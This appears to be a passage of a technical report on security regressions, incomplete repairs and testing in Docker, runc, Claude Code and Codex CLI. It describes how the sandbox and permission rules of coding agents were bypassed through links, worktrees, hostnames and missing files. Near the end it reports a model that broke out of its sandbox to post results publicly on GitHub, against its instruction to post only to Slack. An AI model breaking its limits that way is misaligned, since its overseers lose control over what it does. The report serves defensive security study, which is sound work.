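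The severity score fell from 9.9 to 8.8, although the property and the possible damage had not changed. The underlying ratings differ only in the attacker's assumed position. The 2024 score is for an attacker who can reach the daemon over a network, and the 2026 score is for one who already has local access. A vendor that uses scores to decide which old flaws deserve a permanent test would be letting this assumption influence the decision.

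Docker had two good opportunities to find the size problem earlier. The first was the 2018 patch, which edited a single condition that decided when to forward the body and included the size limit. The second was in 2024, when Docker applied the patch again. The backport (Hyde, *CVE-2024-41110*) is still dated 26 November 2018 and combines the old patch with one follow-up that corrects the login rule. It has 15 new test cases instead of eight, again all about the login rule, and does not change the size limit.

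Reapplying a known patch was a reasonable way to repair many version lines at once, since a new design would have brought new risks to each. But Docker had about three months between noticing the loss and releasing the patches, and could have used part of that time to list every condition under which the daemon withheld a body.

An older test may have made the size limit look correct. Levin's *Fix #20508* repaired a bug that corrupted large requests when a plugin was in use, and added a test that sends messages of three sizes through the function that copies the body for the plugin. For the largest message, the test expects a copy of length zero, with the comment "skip copying body". The test was still in the file when Docker applied the 2024 repair.

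Unlike WebKit's regression test, which passed because a different defence stopped the attack, Levin's test passed because the flawed behaviour was what its author intended. If a developer had changed that function to copy large bodies, the test would have failed and made the correction look like a mistake. Levin's purpose was sound, since the test also confirms that the daemon still receives the whole message. The missing requirement was that a request too large for the plugin to inspect must not go ahead.

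Levin's commit also appears to have introduced the flaw that Docker repaired in 2018. It added a check on the request's stated length. The commit message lists this change as minor but notes that an attacker could still influence the stated length. Hyde's repair added an exception to the check. The size limit was already in the code before Levin's commit.

CVE-2026-34040 therefore fits two of the four kinds of failure. It was an incomplete repair, judged against the promise made in 2024. It also appears to be an original flaw, because the property seems never to have held for large requests. The advisory lists every version before 29.3.1 as affected, and CSO Online's *Old Docker authorization bypass pops up despite previous patch* (2026) reports that the underlying problem had been known since 2016.

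### Testing one request or testing the property

In 2018, Docker could have written a test that sent the reported request and checked that the plugin received the body. This test would have been better than the ones Docker had, and running it on 19.03 would have caught the loss there, but it would not have caught the size problem. The table shows the results that the advisories imply for this test and for a broader one that applies the same check to requests of many sizes and kinds.

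| Docker Engine version | Test of the reported request | Test of the property |
|---|---|---|
| 18.09.0 | Fails | Fails |
| 18.09.1 | Passes | Fails |
| 19.03 to 27.1.0 | Fails | Fails |
| 27.1.1 to 29.3.0 | Passes | Fails |
| 29.3.1 | Passes | Passes |

Both tests are worth having. The test of the reported request is quick, and when it fails a developer knows immediately which repair is missing. The broader test takes more work to write because somebody has to state the property precisely. For Docker, it could be:

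The daemon carries out a request only if the plugin received the same body that the daemon uses, or if the request is on the list of exceptions.

To check this, the vendor installs a test plugin that approves every request and records what it receives. A test build of the daemon records the body it acts on. A program then generates thousands of requests, varying their size, format, address and client, and compares the two records after each one. A request passes if the records match or the daemon refuses it. Because this test checks the property directly, it would have given a different result from Levin's on the first large request.

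The generator can still miss a flaw. If its author had not varied the size, or had stopped below the limit, the broader test would also have passed in 2024. The author should therefore read the code for every condition that can withhold a body and generate requests on both sides of each. Even then, the test covers only a sample of possible requests. A proof, like Amazon's for permission decisions in Cedar, could cover all of them, but only for the parts of the program that the proof describes.

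The list of exceptions needs as much attention as the generator. Without the list, the test reports every login request as a failure, and developers may be tempted to silence it with a broad exception. Half of the 2018 repair dealt with an exception that was too broad. Each entry should have a reason and a reviewer, and the test should include requests that resemble the exception but don't qualify, as Hyde's cases for the login rule do well.

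### Refusing what the plugin cannot inspect

Docker's 2026 repair makes the daemon reject requests above the limit instead of adding another special case. The authorization system used to "silently skip body inspection" for these requests, according to the commit message, which Debian (2026) includes in a package update. Blocking an action when a check cannot run is called failing closed. The commit changed 93 lines of tests and 56 lines of the daemon's code.

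Failing closed can block legitimate large requests, so a second commit on the same day raised the limit fourfold. Any request above the new limit now fails, which users will notice and report, whereas the old behaviour gave them no reason to complain.

The daemon is a better place than the plugins to refuse an incomplete request, because the daemon can detect whether it left something out. A plugin cannot distinguish a request whose body the daemon withheld from the many harmless requests that have no body, and Docker's documentation tells plugin authors that they will get the body. One could still argue that the plugins should have been responsible, since Docker's 2024 advisory notes that a plugin might approve the incomplete request "if not set to deny by default", and according to a comment in Hyde's patch, plugins are expected to reject a request that arrives empty. Agent tools face the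 same choice whenever a permission check meets a command that it cannot fully interpret, and the safe response is to ask the user or refuse.

Version 29.3.1 fixed another permission flaw that a test had helped to hide. When a user installs a Docker plugin, the daemon compares the privileges that the plugin requests with those that the user approved. The comparison used to start at the second item of each list, so it never checked the first, and a plugin that requested only one privilege was not checked at all. According to the commit message in Debian's update, one existing test had passed only because of this error. The developers corrected that test and added four cases, including two in which only the first item differs. Breaking the code on purpose to see whether the tests fail, the control that WebKit's test lacked, would probably have exposed this gap too.

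Debian's security team dated its update for the stable release 13 August 2026, 141 days after Docker released these repairs. The team kept Docker 26.1.5 and copied the individual repairs into it. One repair used a function that Debian's older version of the Go language lacks, so the team wrote a substitute. Because the resulting code differs slightly from anything Docker released, Docker's test results do not fully apply to it.

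### runc: a lost repair and a partial one

runc has had both kinds of trouble with the rules that confine a container. On many Linux systems, a kernel module such as AppArmor or SELinux restricts what each process can do, and a label on the process determines which rules apply. runc sets the label by writing to a special file that the kernel provides. A flaw from 2019 let an attacker divert this write to a dummy file. The write appeared to succeed, but the container's process ran without the intended label.

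GitLab's *CVE-2023-27561* (2023) records a regression of CVE-2019-19921, one of two related runc flaws from 2019. The regression affected versions 1.0.0-rc95 to 1.1.4 and was repaired in 1.1.5. Auditors can therefore look in rc95 for the change that undid the original repair. Cascella (2023), in *CVE-2023-27561 runc*, a bug report at Red Hat, gives the range only as "through 1.1.4", although the title calls the flaw a regression. Neither record identifies the change in rc95 or shows whether it was itself a security repair. If it was, that would be a strong reason to rerun all old security tests on emergency releases.

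Each distributor has to do the same work for a lost repair as for a new flaw. Red Hat opened the bug report on 6 March 2023. It began releasing fixes for its OpenShift container platform in May, but didn't release those for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 and 9 until November.

The gap in the repair became public in November 2025 as CVE-2025-52881. The old mitigation made runc check that it was writing the label to one of the kernel's special files, but not that it was the right one, so an attacker could still divert the write to another file of the same kind. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *runc container escape and denial of service due to arbitrary write gadgets* (2025), all known versions were vulnerable. The flaw affected more than labels, because runc changes other kernel settings by writing to similar files. In the worst case, an attacker could escape from the container.

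Public records differ on which 2019 flaw was only partly repaired. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-52881* list CVE-2019-16884. runc's release notes and advisory list CVE-2019-19921, the flaw that had already returned in rc95. The public announcement, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025), includes both numbers in one sentence, as if someone had corrected one without deleting it. Ubuntu and Red Hat may have worked from an earlier draft. If runc's version is right, the same repair was first lost and later shown to be too narrow. Anyone who files regression tests by CVE number should check the code's history before deciding which old test to extend.

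runc's developers already knew that the mitigation was weak. They had discussed this kind of attack publicly at conferences as "future work" and were building a more thorough defence when other researchers reported the flaw. An incomplete fix can therefore be a deliberate choice. Shipping a narrow repair in 2019 was better than leaving users with none. But a CVE record has no status for "partly repaired". A user who read that a version was unaffected had little reason to suspect that the developers expected a stronger attack.

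This time the developers checked every place where runc writes to a file, and switched the writes to kernel files to a safer set of functions. The advisory lists 16 patches for this flaw alone. Sarai also reported that the project was considering static analysis to detect similar mistakes. The new design would suit this, since a simple automatic check could reject any write to a kernel file that bypasses those functions. The check would also cover code that developers add later, which a one-time audit cannot.

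The design that exposed runc to CVE-2025-52881 had a security purpose. runc writes through the container's own copy of the kernel's special files to avoid a type of attack known from 2016. LXC, another container program, appears to use the host's copy and is probably not vulnerable to the 2025 flaw. Switching runc to the host's copy might have passed a test for that flaw while exposing runc to the older attack again, so a vendor needs to keep tests for both problems and run them together.

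The same announcement covers two other flaws in runc. LXC seems to have bugs similar to some of the flaws in the announcement, but its developers don't treat them as security flaws, because LXC's policy is that containers without a separate set of user identities are insecure anyway. The same behavior can therefore break a guarantee in one product but not in another.

The three runc flaws also show why vendors should not rely on one defence to make up for weaknesses in another. Docker's default AppArmor rules would have blocked attacks through CVE-2025-31133, but CVE-2025-52881 let an attacker run a container without those rules, so an attacker who combined the two flaws could get past both defences. While repairing CVE-2025-31133, the developers also found that if runc couldn't hide a sensitive file from the container in the usual way, it was written to ignore the error and leave the file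 visible.

### What the November 2025 repairs broke

runc's developers told vendors about the three flaws on 16 October 2025, under an agreement to keep them secret, and published the repairs 20 days later. The releases contained more than 20 patches. These overlapped so much that the project could not separate them by flaw, and Sarai advised vendors to take the complete new versions.

Late in the secret period, vendors' tests turned up three problems. None of them was a security flaw, but each could stop a working container from starting or running properly:

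- On busy machines, harmless changes to the file system could interrupt one of runc's new checks. runc retried up to 32 times, then refused to start the container and reported a possible attack. Sarai estimated a worst-case failure rate of about 3 percent, based on extreme loads on a 16-core laptop.
- The new code deliberately rejected containers that attach storage at a link pointing to a missing file. A survey of public images had suggested that this was very rare, but more than one vendor reported it.
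- A developer tool at SUSE, where Sarai works, stopped working with containers that run without administrator rights. Sarai had not found the cause by the time of the release.

Two extra patches addressed the problems with busy machines and broken links. With the first patch applied, Sarai ran more than 50,000 tests without a failure, and some vendors saw almost no failures in three to four days of heavy load. Vendors' early copies included neither patch, so anyone who had prepared an update from those copies needed to rebuild it.

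The secret period was useful because vendors found problems that the project's own testing had missed, but only a small group could take part. Public testing might have found more, but it would have revealed the flaws to attackers before a repair existed. A longer secret period would have allowed more testing while leaving users exposed for longer, though Sarai's account contains no evidence that attackers were using the flaws at the time. It is therefore hard to judge whether 20 days was too short.

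Ubuntu published its update on 4 November. Twenty days later, Ubuntu's *USN-7851-2* (2025) announced a correction because the move to a new runc release had "caused regressions" in two packages. The notice does not describe the regressions, and the corrected packages still contain runc 1.3.3. The regressions may have come from the security patches, other changes in the new release or Ubuntu's packaging. For Docker, Debian copies only the repairs, which avoids unrelated changes but creates a combination of code that few other people test.

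Docker has had similar problems while releasing quickly. Docker's *release notes* list 38 releases of version 29 between 10 November 2025 and 24 November 2026, about one every ten days. Version 29.5.1 repaired three flaws in the command that copies files into and out of containers, and two days later 29.5.2 repaired a failure that 29.5.1 had caused in the same command. Version 29.7.0, which also contained a security repair, needed two rounds of corrections within six days.

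A security repair that breaks working programs can weaken isolation, because users may give up the protection to get their programs running again. In May 2026, Docker 29.4.2 blocked a route to a serious kernel flaw but also stopped some 32-bit programs from running. Docker warned users not to switch off the whole filter on kernel requests in response. It offered a looser filter instead, and acknowledged that containers using it were still open to attack. Five days later, 29.4.3 blocked the route without stopping the 32-bit programs. Security repairs therefore need tests of common programs as well as security tests.

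Version 29.4.3 also fixed a fault in upgrades. When the daemon restarted after an upgrade, it did not load the new default AppArmor rules, so the old ones stayed in force until the machine rebooted. A test on a fresh installation would have missed this, because there were no old rules to keep. To catch it, the vendor has to install the previous version, upgrade it as a user would, and then test which limits apply.

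Docker 29.8.0, released on 3 September 2026, weakened isolation by making certain network ports reachable through the host's IPv6 addresses. Its release notes mention a change to how Docker publishes those ports, but not this effect. Five weeks later, in the notes for 29.9.0, Docker said that the earlier release had "incidentally enabled" the access and that it was now tested and supported. Docker may well have wanted the feature, but administrators who relied on those ports being closed to IPv6 had no warning. A test that listed every reachable port before and after the update would have given Docker the chance to decide whether to allow the access before releasing it.

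## Claude Code and Codex CLI: sandbox and permission flaws across fast releases

Docker averaged one release about every ten days. Claude Code releases came about seven times as often, with at least 20 between 14 October and 10 November 2026, or one every 1.4 days. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) also lists ten releases from 10 to 18 April. By 3 December the newest version was 2.1.335, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Codex CLI releases were less frequent. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists nine from 27 October to 18 November, one every two or three days.

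At this pace, a three-day security review of Claude Code is about two versions out of date when it ends. Reviewers can't always tell from the release notes what has changed. The notes for two of Claude Code's 20 autumn releases contain only the line "Bug fixes and reliability improvements", and OpenAI described no changes for Codex 0.167.1 and 0.169.1. The notes for Codex 0.170.0 list 48 changes, of which at least seven concern the sandbox or permissions. Even a vendor that retested the sandbox only when the sandbox code changed would have had to retest it for that release.

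### What the two tools promise

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, Anthropic promises that shell commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The tool normally prompts the user before a command connects to a site they have not yet allowed. Reading is less restricted, and users have to add a setting to keep commands from reading their home folder.

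In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without approval because the sandbox is supposed to limit the damage they can do. If the sandbox fails, those commands run unconfined and nobody has approved them. Deny rules still apply in this mode, as do ask rules for particular commands.

Some programs do not work inside the sandbox, so Claude may retry a failed command outside it. Claude Code usually asks the user first, but an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. A user who wrote the rule to avoid repeated prompts may not expect it to let the command run outside the sandbox.

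A strict mode turns these retries off, but its behavior has changed between versions. Before 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn the retries back on even if the user's own settings had turned them off. Before 2.1.260, strict mode also confined commands that users typed themselves, but it now does so only in certain sessions. A test of those commands written for 2.1.259 could therefore be obsolete on 2.1.260. Anthropic's documentation gives the version number for both changes, so an auditor can tell which guarantees apply to an installed copy.

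Codex is similarly supposed to limit where it can write. NIST's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* describes a boundary around the folder where the user started the session, and a separate restriction that turns off network access. According to the security company Aikido, some sensitive paths inside that boundary are also supposed to be read-only, including the folder where Git stores a repository's data.

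### Sandbox flaws in the public record

Radical Notion's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* shows 34 CVE records for Claude Code as of June 2026. None was on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The table covers the main sandbox flaws in Claude Code and Codex CLI, including two without a CVE.

| Flaw | Property that failed | Affected versions | Repaired in | Kind of failure |
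|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66479, Claude Code | An empty list of allowed sites blocks the network | From the sandbox's launch on 20 October 2025 | Update of 26 November 2025 | Original flaw |
| Hostname flaw without a CVE, Claude Code | Commands reach only approved sites | From the sandbox's launch | 2.1.88 or 2.1.90 (sources differ) | Original flaw |
| CVE-2026-25725, Claude Code on Linux | Sandboxed code cannot change the tool's settings | All before 2.1.2 | 2.1.2 | Probably an original flaw |
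| CVE-2026-39861, Claude Code | Sandboxed code cannot cause writes outside the project | All before 2.1.64 | 2.1.64 | Probably an original flaw |
| CVE-2026-55607, Claude Code | The same, when the tool handles Git worktrees | 2.1.38 to 2.1.162 | 2.1.163 | Probably a regression |
| CVE-2026-88968, Claude Code on macOS | Sandboxed code cannot redirect an edit outside the project | All before 2.1.251 | 2.1.251 | Unsettled |
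| CVE-2025-59532, Codex | Commands write only inside the folder where the session started | 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 | 0.39.0 | Unsettled |
| Aikido's entry without a CVE, Codex on Linux | Sandboxed code cannot change Git's data | 0.1.0 to 0.80.0 | 0.81.0 | Probably an original flaw |

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the flaw CVE-2025-66479 caused the sandbox to treat a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic as permission to connect anywhere. Users who chose the strictest setting got no network protection for 37 days. A test that set an empty allowlist and attempted one connection would have exposed the error, but comparing releases would not have.

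GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) lists all Claude Code versions before 2.1.2 as affected. That range must be too broad, because Claude Code existed before it had this sandbox. The flaw probably dates from the sandbox's launch, but the record establishes only that it ended with 2.1.2.

The sandbox made one of Claude Code's settings files read-only, but protected another only if it already existed when the session began. If that file was missing, code in the sandbox could create it and add commands that Claude Code would run with the user's full rights at the next start. A test in a project that already had the file would have passed, so the vendor also needed to run the test in a project without it.

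### Two parts that were safe separately

In CVE-2026-39861, the sandbox stopped a command from writing outside the project but let it create a link, a file that points to another location, to somewhere outside. Claude Code's own file-writing tool, which runs outside the sandbox, followed these links without asking the user. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) explains that the forbidden write required both the sandboxed command and the file-writing tool.

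A vendor could therefore have confirmed that the sandbox blocked outside writes and that the file tool asked before making them, and still have shipped this flaw. A test for it has to let a sandboxed command change the project and then run the unsandboxed tool on the result. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* summarises Pillar Security's July 2026 findings on four coding agents, which were of the same general type, in that programs outside a sandbox may later trust files that an agent wrote inside it.

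Anthropic fixed CVE-2026-39861 in Claude Code 2.1.64, but later versions had a similar flaw. The blog post *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox ...* (rulestack, 2026) describes CVE-2026-88968, which again let sandboxed code influence where the unsandboxed file tool wrote. The earlier fix may have left a route open, a later change may have undone part of it, or the two flaws may have had separate causes. The affected range, "below 2.1.251", is compatible with all three explanations.

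### A range that starts partway

A Git worktree is an extra working copy of a repository in its own folder. Claude Code allowed worktrees that could make Git misidentify where a repository's data was, and an attacker could use this to overwrite files in the user's home folder and run code outside the macOS sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) lists the affected versions as 2.1.38 up to, but not including, 2.1.163.

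The affected versions start at 2.1.38, which suggests that a new or changed worktree feature broke the sandbox guarantee, though Anthropic's advisory doesn't identify the change. Claude Code could create an unsafe worktree, and it could also move into a worktree outside the sandbox. Version 2.1.105 added a way to switch into an existing worktree, so some of the exposure may be newer than 2.1.38.

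OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) lists 99 affected releases. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.49* dates an early one to about 19 February 2026, and Anthropic released the fix in the first week of June, so the flaw lasted more than three months. Testing each release would have caught the flaw only if a test tried to escape the sandbox through a worktree. In August, Anthropic (2026) further tightened the isolation between worktrees by extending it from file edits to shell commands.

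CVE-2026-39861 affects every version before 2.1.64, and CVE-2026-55607 affects versions 2.1.38 to 2.1.162. Together they cover every version from the sandbox's launch until June 2026, so a user could not have avoided the problem by going back to an older release. CVE-2026-55607 can reasonably be called a regression in worktree handling, but the broader guarantee that sandboxed code cannot cause writes outside the project had not held in any earlier version either.

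### Codex: a boundary that the model could move

CVE-2025-59532 was a flaw in Codex CLI's sandbox that let the model change where commands could write. The model suggests a working folder for each command, and Codex could treat that folder as the writable area, even if it was outside the project. Network restrictions still held. In version 0.39.0, OpenAI based the writable area on the folder where the user had started the session.

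The affected range starts at 0.2.0, and Aikido's entry shows that a 0.1.0 existed, so a change in 0.2.0 might have introduced the flaw. The command-line option for choosing a sandbox mode did not cause it, because NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.3.0* shows that OpenAI added that option in 0.3.0. But 0.2.0 may also have been the first version in which this sandbox worked in its later form, in which case that form had the flaw from the start.

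Outsiders can probably settle the question for Codex by looking up when the faulty lines first appeared, because its code is public and NIST's record links to the commit that repaired the flaw. The security company Miggo tried to trace an earlier permission flaw in Claude Code and failed. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-59829*, the public repository had no entry for the repaired version, 1.0.120, or for any other 1.x version. Most of the table's classifications of Claude Code flaws therefore rest on version ranges and descriptions alone.

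It is harder to tell whether other Codex flaws were there from the start or came from later edits. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, published three on 10 September 2026, 100 days after reporting them to OpenAI. One concerned the arguments of Git commands, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). The other two concerned settings files, as in Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026). Each could let an attacker run code as the user, and OpenAI has repaired all three. The stated cause of each is insufficient checking of input, which is equally consistent with either origin.

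OpenAI and the Zero Day Initiative also disagreed about whether another report described a broken sandbox guarantee. vuln.today's *OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) dates the advisory, ZDI-26-305, to 28 April and rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10. OffSeq's *ZDI-26-305* reports that OpenAI had not released a fix, considered the flaw outside the default product, and did not accept it for a reward. OpenAI's position is legitimate if users can easily tell which configurations the guarantee covers, but anyone who runs Codex in the affected configuration faces the same practical risk either way.

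### Permission rules that failed repeatedly

Permission rules depend on the tool interpreting commands correctly, and Claude Code has repeatedly misinterpreted them. OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025) recorded an interpretation error in August 2025 that let a command run without the user's approval. OSV's *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025) described another in September in almost the same words. OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025) recorded a third in November, in which a command that Claude Code had accepted as read-only could write files.

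Two of these problems seem to have returned in some form. Version 1.0.120 fixed deny rules that failed to account for links. A few months later, Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for @anthropic-ai/claude-code in npm* listed new advisories, one about links and deny rules and one about the text-editing program involved in the November flaw. The original fixes look incomplete, but nobody outside Anthropic can rule out regressions without the code.

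The property "a denied action never happens" also failed in other ways:

- The user impactaky, in *A Deny Read Bug in Claude Code's Bubblewrap Sandbox*, found that rules against reading certain files did not work properly in the Linux sandbox. Anthropic repaired this in 2.1.40.
- Version 2.1.74 stopped users' allow rules from overriding ask rules set by administrators, according to Anthropic.
- Deny rules could fail on very long commands until 2.1.90, as VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reported.
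- Version 2.1.113 made deny rules cover commands that start through certain other programs. It also repaired a fault that let commands leave the sandbox without a permission prompt.

These failures had different causes, so a regression test for each fix would probably miss the next failure. As with Docker, the vendor also needs tests that check whether the isolation and permission guarantees themselves hold.

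In September 2026, one mistake disabled two defences in Claude Code. *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (2026), an article on the developer blog of the Japanese company Classmethod, explains that the tool had been discarding file rules whose paths contained parentheses. The sandbox builds part of its own policy from those rules, so it ignored them too, leaving folders writable that should have been read-only. Testing each defence with the other switched off would have revealed both failures, but a vendor would have been wrong to count the defences as independent protections. Claude Code could also have failed closed, as Docker now does, by refusing to start when it could not interpret a rule.

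Users' own checks can fail in the same way. Claude Code lets users add hooks, which are commands that run at set points and can block an action. According to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.191*, hooks that listed several tools separated by commas had never run, and users got no warning.

Another recent fix, in version 2.1.335, was for long commands on Windows, which could be cut short before reaching the shell. The tool now either delivers them whole or refuses them. The release notes list this as an ordinary bug, but if the permission check examined the full text, the tool was approving one command and running another, the same type of mismatch that broke Docker's authorization plugins.

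### What the vendors call a regression

Anthropic sometimes states in its release notes which version introduced a bug. In the notes for 10 to 18 April 2026, it does so for three bugs, which affected pasting a login code, a keyboard shortcut and connections to external tools, but for none of the permission and sandbox fixes. Those flaws may all have been present since the features were first released, or Anthropic may not have looked for their origin. If it added the version to these entries, which would take a few words, users would know how long they had been exposed.

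One labelled regression does concern permissions, but it made the tool too strict. In August 2026, version 2.1.232 changed how Claude Code checked certain links on Windows and commands that take input from a file. Auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user, then kept asking the user to approve ordinary commands on Windows. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.233* shows that Anthropic fixed this in the next version, calling it "a 2.1.232 regression". In the same release, Anthropic withdrew both new checks and said a narrower version would return later.

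Withdrawing the checks was defensible, since people who see constant prompts may approve them without reading or switch to a looser mode. But a team that tested the checks on 2.1.232 and then updated to 2.1.233 would have been relying on protection that was no longer there. Anthropic announced the withdrawal in the release notes, so a team that read them could have found out.

On April 16, Anthropic stopped requiring approval for some read-only commands, and the next day it made several rules stricter. Tests need to cover both loosened and tightened permission checks.

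OpenAI's closest equivalent is in the notes for Codex 0.170.0, dated 18 November 2026, which list a fix for "permission updates and child threads losing existing sandbox restrictions". A child thread is a conversation started by another one, and it should have at least the same limits as its parent. OpenAI was replacing an older format for sandbox settings at the time, and one of the two linked changes preserves old settings during conversion. The conversion may therefore have caused part of the loss, much as a cleanup removed WebKit's counted reference. The notes do not give the version where the loss began, so it could also predate the conversion.

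Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent works out a plan before making changes, has had two similar updates. If a session leaves this mode unexpectedly, the agent may act sooner than the user intended. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) describes an August fix for sessions that left plan mode when a user resumed them, including in VS Code. According to the December notes for version 2.1.335, VS Code sessions in plan mode now reopen in it after a reload or restart. The August fix applied only when no permission mode was set, so it may have been too narrow.

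### Deliberate changes to a guarantee

Some updates weaken a limit on purpose. MCP servers are programs that give the agent additional tools, and administrators can list which ones are allowed. On 20 October 2026, Anthropic changed how that list works and warned in the release notes that some servers the list used to exclude would load after the upgrade. To keep them out, administrators had to add them to a separate list of denied servers.

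On 9 November, Anthropic changed the permission rules for mods, which are extensions to Claude Code that the model can also write. A mod's actions no longer cause a permission prompt, even if the user has set a rule to always ask before that action. Deny rules and an organisation's policy still apply. This was one of more than 20 changes in the release, which also introduced a new default version of the Fable model that might treat the agent's limits differently.

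Neither change is a flaw, and the release notes listed both from the start, unlike Docker's opening of network ports over IPv6. A test of the old rule would still alert an organisation to the change, so its administrators wouldn't have to rely on spotting one line in a long list of release notes.

Other changes add protection, such as a setting Anthropic introduced on 30 October that stops the built-in editing tools from writing outside the working folders in every permission mode. These tools run outside the sandbox, and the setting brings them closer to the limit the sandbox places on shell commands, but users have to know about it and turn it on.

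### The dispute over an unannounced repair

The hostname flaw in the table led to a public argument about silent fixes, which are security fixes that a vendor ships without identifying them in an advisory or release note. Claude Code's network filter checked the requested hostname against the user's list of approved sites. A crafted hostname could pass this check while the operating system connected to a different site. Security researcher Aonan Guan told SecurityWeek that this had been possible since the sandbox launched on 20 October 2025.

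Guan reported the flaw through Anthropic's bug bounty programme on 3 April 2026. Anthropic marked the report as a duplicate, and Guan objected that the company had neither assigned a CVE nor mentioned the problem in its release notes. Anthropic replied that its own security team had found and fixed the flaw before Guan's report. It had added the fix to the sandbox library's public code on 27 March and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* gives the same dates and notes the missing CVE.

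Guan instead names 2.1.90, released on 1 April, as the repaired version. The gap between the releases is short, but it matters to anyone still running 2.1.88 or 2.1.89. An advisory would normally have settled which version has the repair. Without one, 2.1.90 is the safer minimum because it is repaired according to both accounts.

Anthropic's dates, if correct, explain why it treated the report as a duplicate, but they don't address Guan's complaint that users never learned about the flaw. The sandbox had been open to this attack for 162 days. A team that had used it to protect passwords or access keys might have wanted to check its logs and replace those credentials, since installing the fix does nothing about data that has already leaked.

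Repairing a flaw quietly avoids showing attackers where to look while some users still have the old version. But this repair was public in the library's code for four days before it reached users (a delay called the patch gap), so attackers who followed that code could have found it anyway. Anthropic could also have published an advisory later, as it did for CVE-2026-39861. That repair was in version 2.1.64, and an unofficial *Claude Code Changelog* (2026) dates the later 2.1.69 to 5 March, so users had the repair at least 47 days before the advisory of 21 April.

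The sandbox's early status is a weaker excuse for its flaws. Anthropic's launch post, *Beyond permission prompts*, called the sandbox a "research preview" in one copy and a "beta" in another, while SecurityWeek describes it as generally available from launch. Users can reasonably expect more defects in a preview. But the post also explained that without network isolation, an attacker who controlled the agent could steal sensitive files, so Anthropic knew how much depended on the network filter.

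Guan also criticized how Anthropic disclosed CVE-2025-66479, the empty-list flaw. Anthropic did get a CVE for it, but for the sandbox library rather than Claude Code, and did not warn Claude Code users. Guan pointed out that most of them do not know the library by name. Someone searching for CVEs under "Claude Code" could have missed the flaw, which a record naming both products would have avoided.

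OpenAI has also fixed flaws without a CVE. Aikido labels its entry about Git's data "Pre-CVE" and says it found the flaw before any public disclosure. Aikido rates the risk as low, and OpenAI may have seen the change as a general improvement rather than a security fix. It's unclear from the record whether OpenAI later published its own advisory.

### Automatic updates and pinned versions

Claude Code normally updates itself, which solves the most common problem with security fixes, which is that people don't install them. According to advisories from 2026, including the one for CVE-2026-55607, users on standard automatic updates already have the fix. For two early flaws, Anthropic also forced users to update. GitLab (2025) reports that Anthropic had retired all versions before 1.0.24, and GitLab's copy of the advisory for a flaw in folder restrictions says the same.

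OpenAI told Codex users with version 0.38.0 or earlier to update through their package manager or reinstall the tool. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) adds that people who used the Codex extension for their code editor needed to update it separately, to version 0.4.12. Someone with both could update one and still have the flaw in the other.

Automatic updates help only after somebody has found a flaw. They delivered 99 releases containing CVE-2026-55607 before delivering the fix. They also spread new regressions within days and replace a version an organisation has tested with one it hasn't.

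For these reasons, some teams pin a version, keeping one release until they decide to change it. This is common on machines that build software automatically, where an unexpected change can stop work. Pinning preserves whatever the team has verified along with every flaw in that version, so the team depends on advisories to learn when it has to change versions.

A silent fix harms these users most. For example, a team that pinned Claude Code 2.1.87 on Linux in March 2026 could reasonably conclude that its sandbox had no known flaws. That version already contains the fixes for the earlier sandbox advisories in the table. Of the later ones, CVE-2026-55607 refers to the macOS sandbox and CVE-2026-88968 applies to macOS. But the team would still have the hostname flaw, which no advisory mentions.

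Claude Code users have been able to choose between a "stable" and a "latest" release channel since January 2026 (NewReleases, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.3*). A slower channel gives other people time to find regressions first, but it presumably delays fixes too. In June 2026, Anthropic also let organisations that manage their employees' copies set a range of allowed versions. An administrator could raise the minimum after each advisory to exclude versions with known flaws, without forcing everyone onto a release that is only a day old.

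Teams can also test the limits themselves after an update. Anthropic's documentation includes a short check in which the user asks Claude to run several commands, one of which tries to create a file in the home folder. Claude has to run them because commands that a person types usually run outside the sandbox. The check would show that the sandbox was off or had failed to start, but it would not have revealed most of the flaws in the table, which depended on a particular kind of link, worktree, hostname or missing file.

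## Model updates that change how an agent treats its limits

An agent can start treating its limits differently even if the user keeps the same version of Codex or Claude Code and changes no settings, because the model usually runs on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can replace it at any time. This matters most for limits that depend entirely on the model following them, such as instructions in a CLAUDE.md file.

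A model update can also change how an agent responds to its sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work on its own for long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a sandbox restriction, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways out. In one evaluation, it was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark it was working on asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on the submission.

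The sandbox presumably had this weakness from the start, but anyone who judged it by what agents had done in it would have thought it sound until the model changed. A vendor therefore has reason to retest its sandbox when it introduces a more capable model, even if the sandbox itself hasn't changed.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a regression found before release

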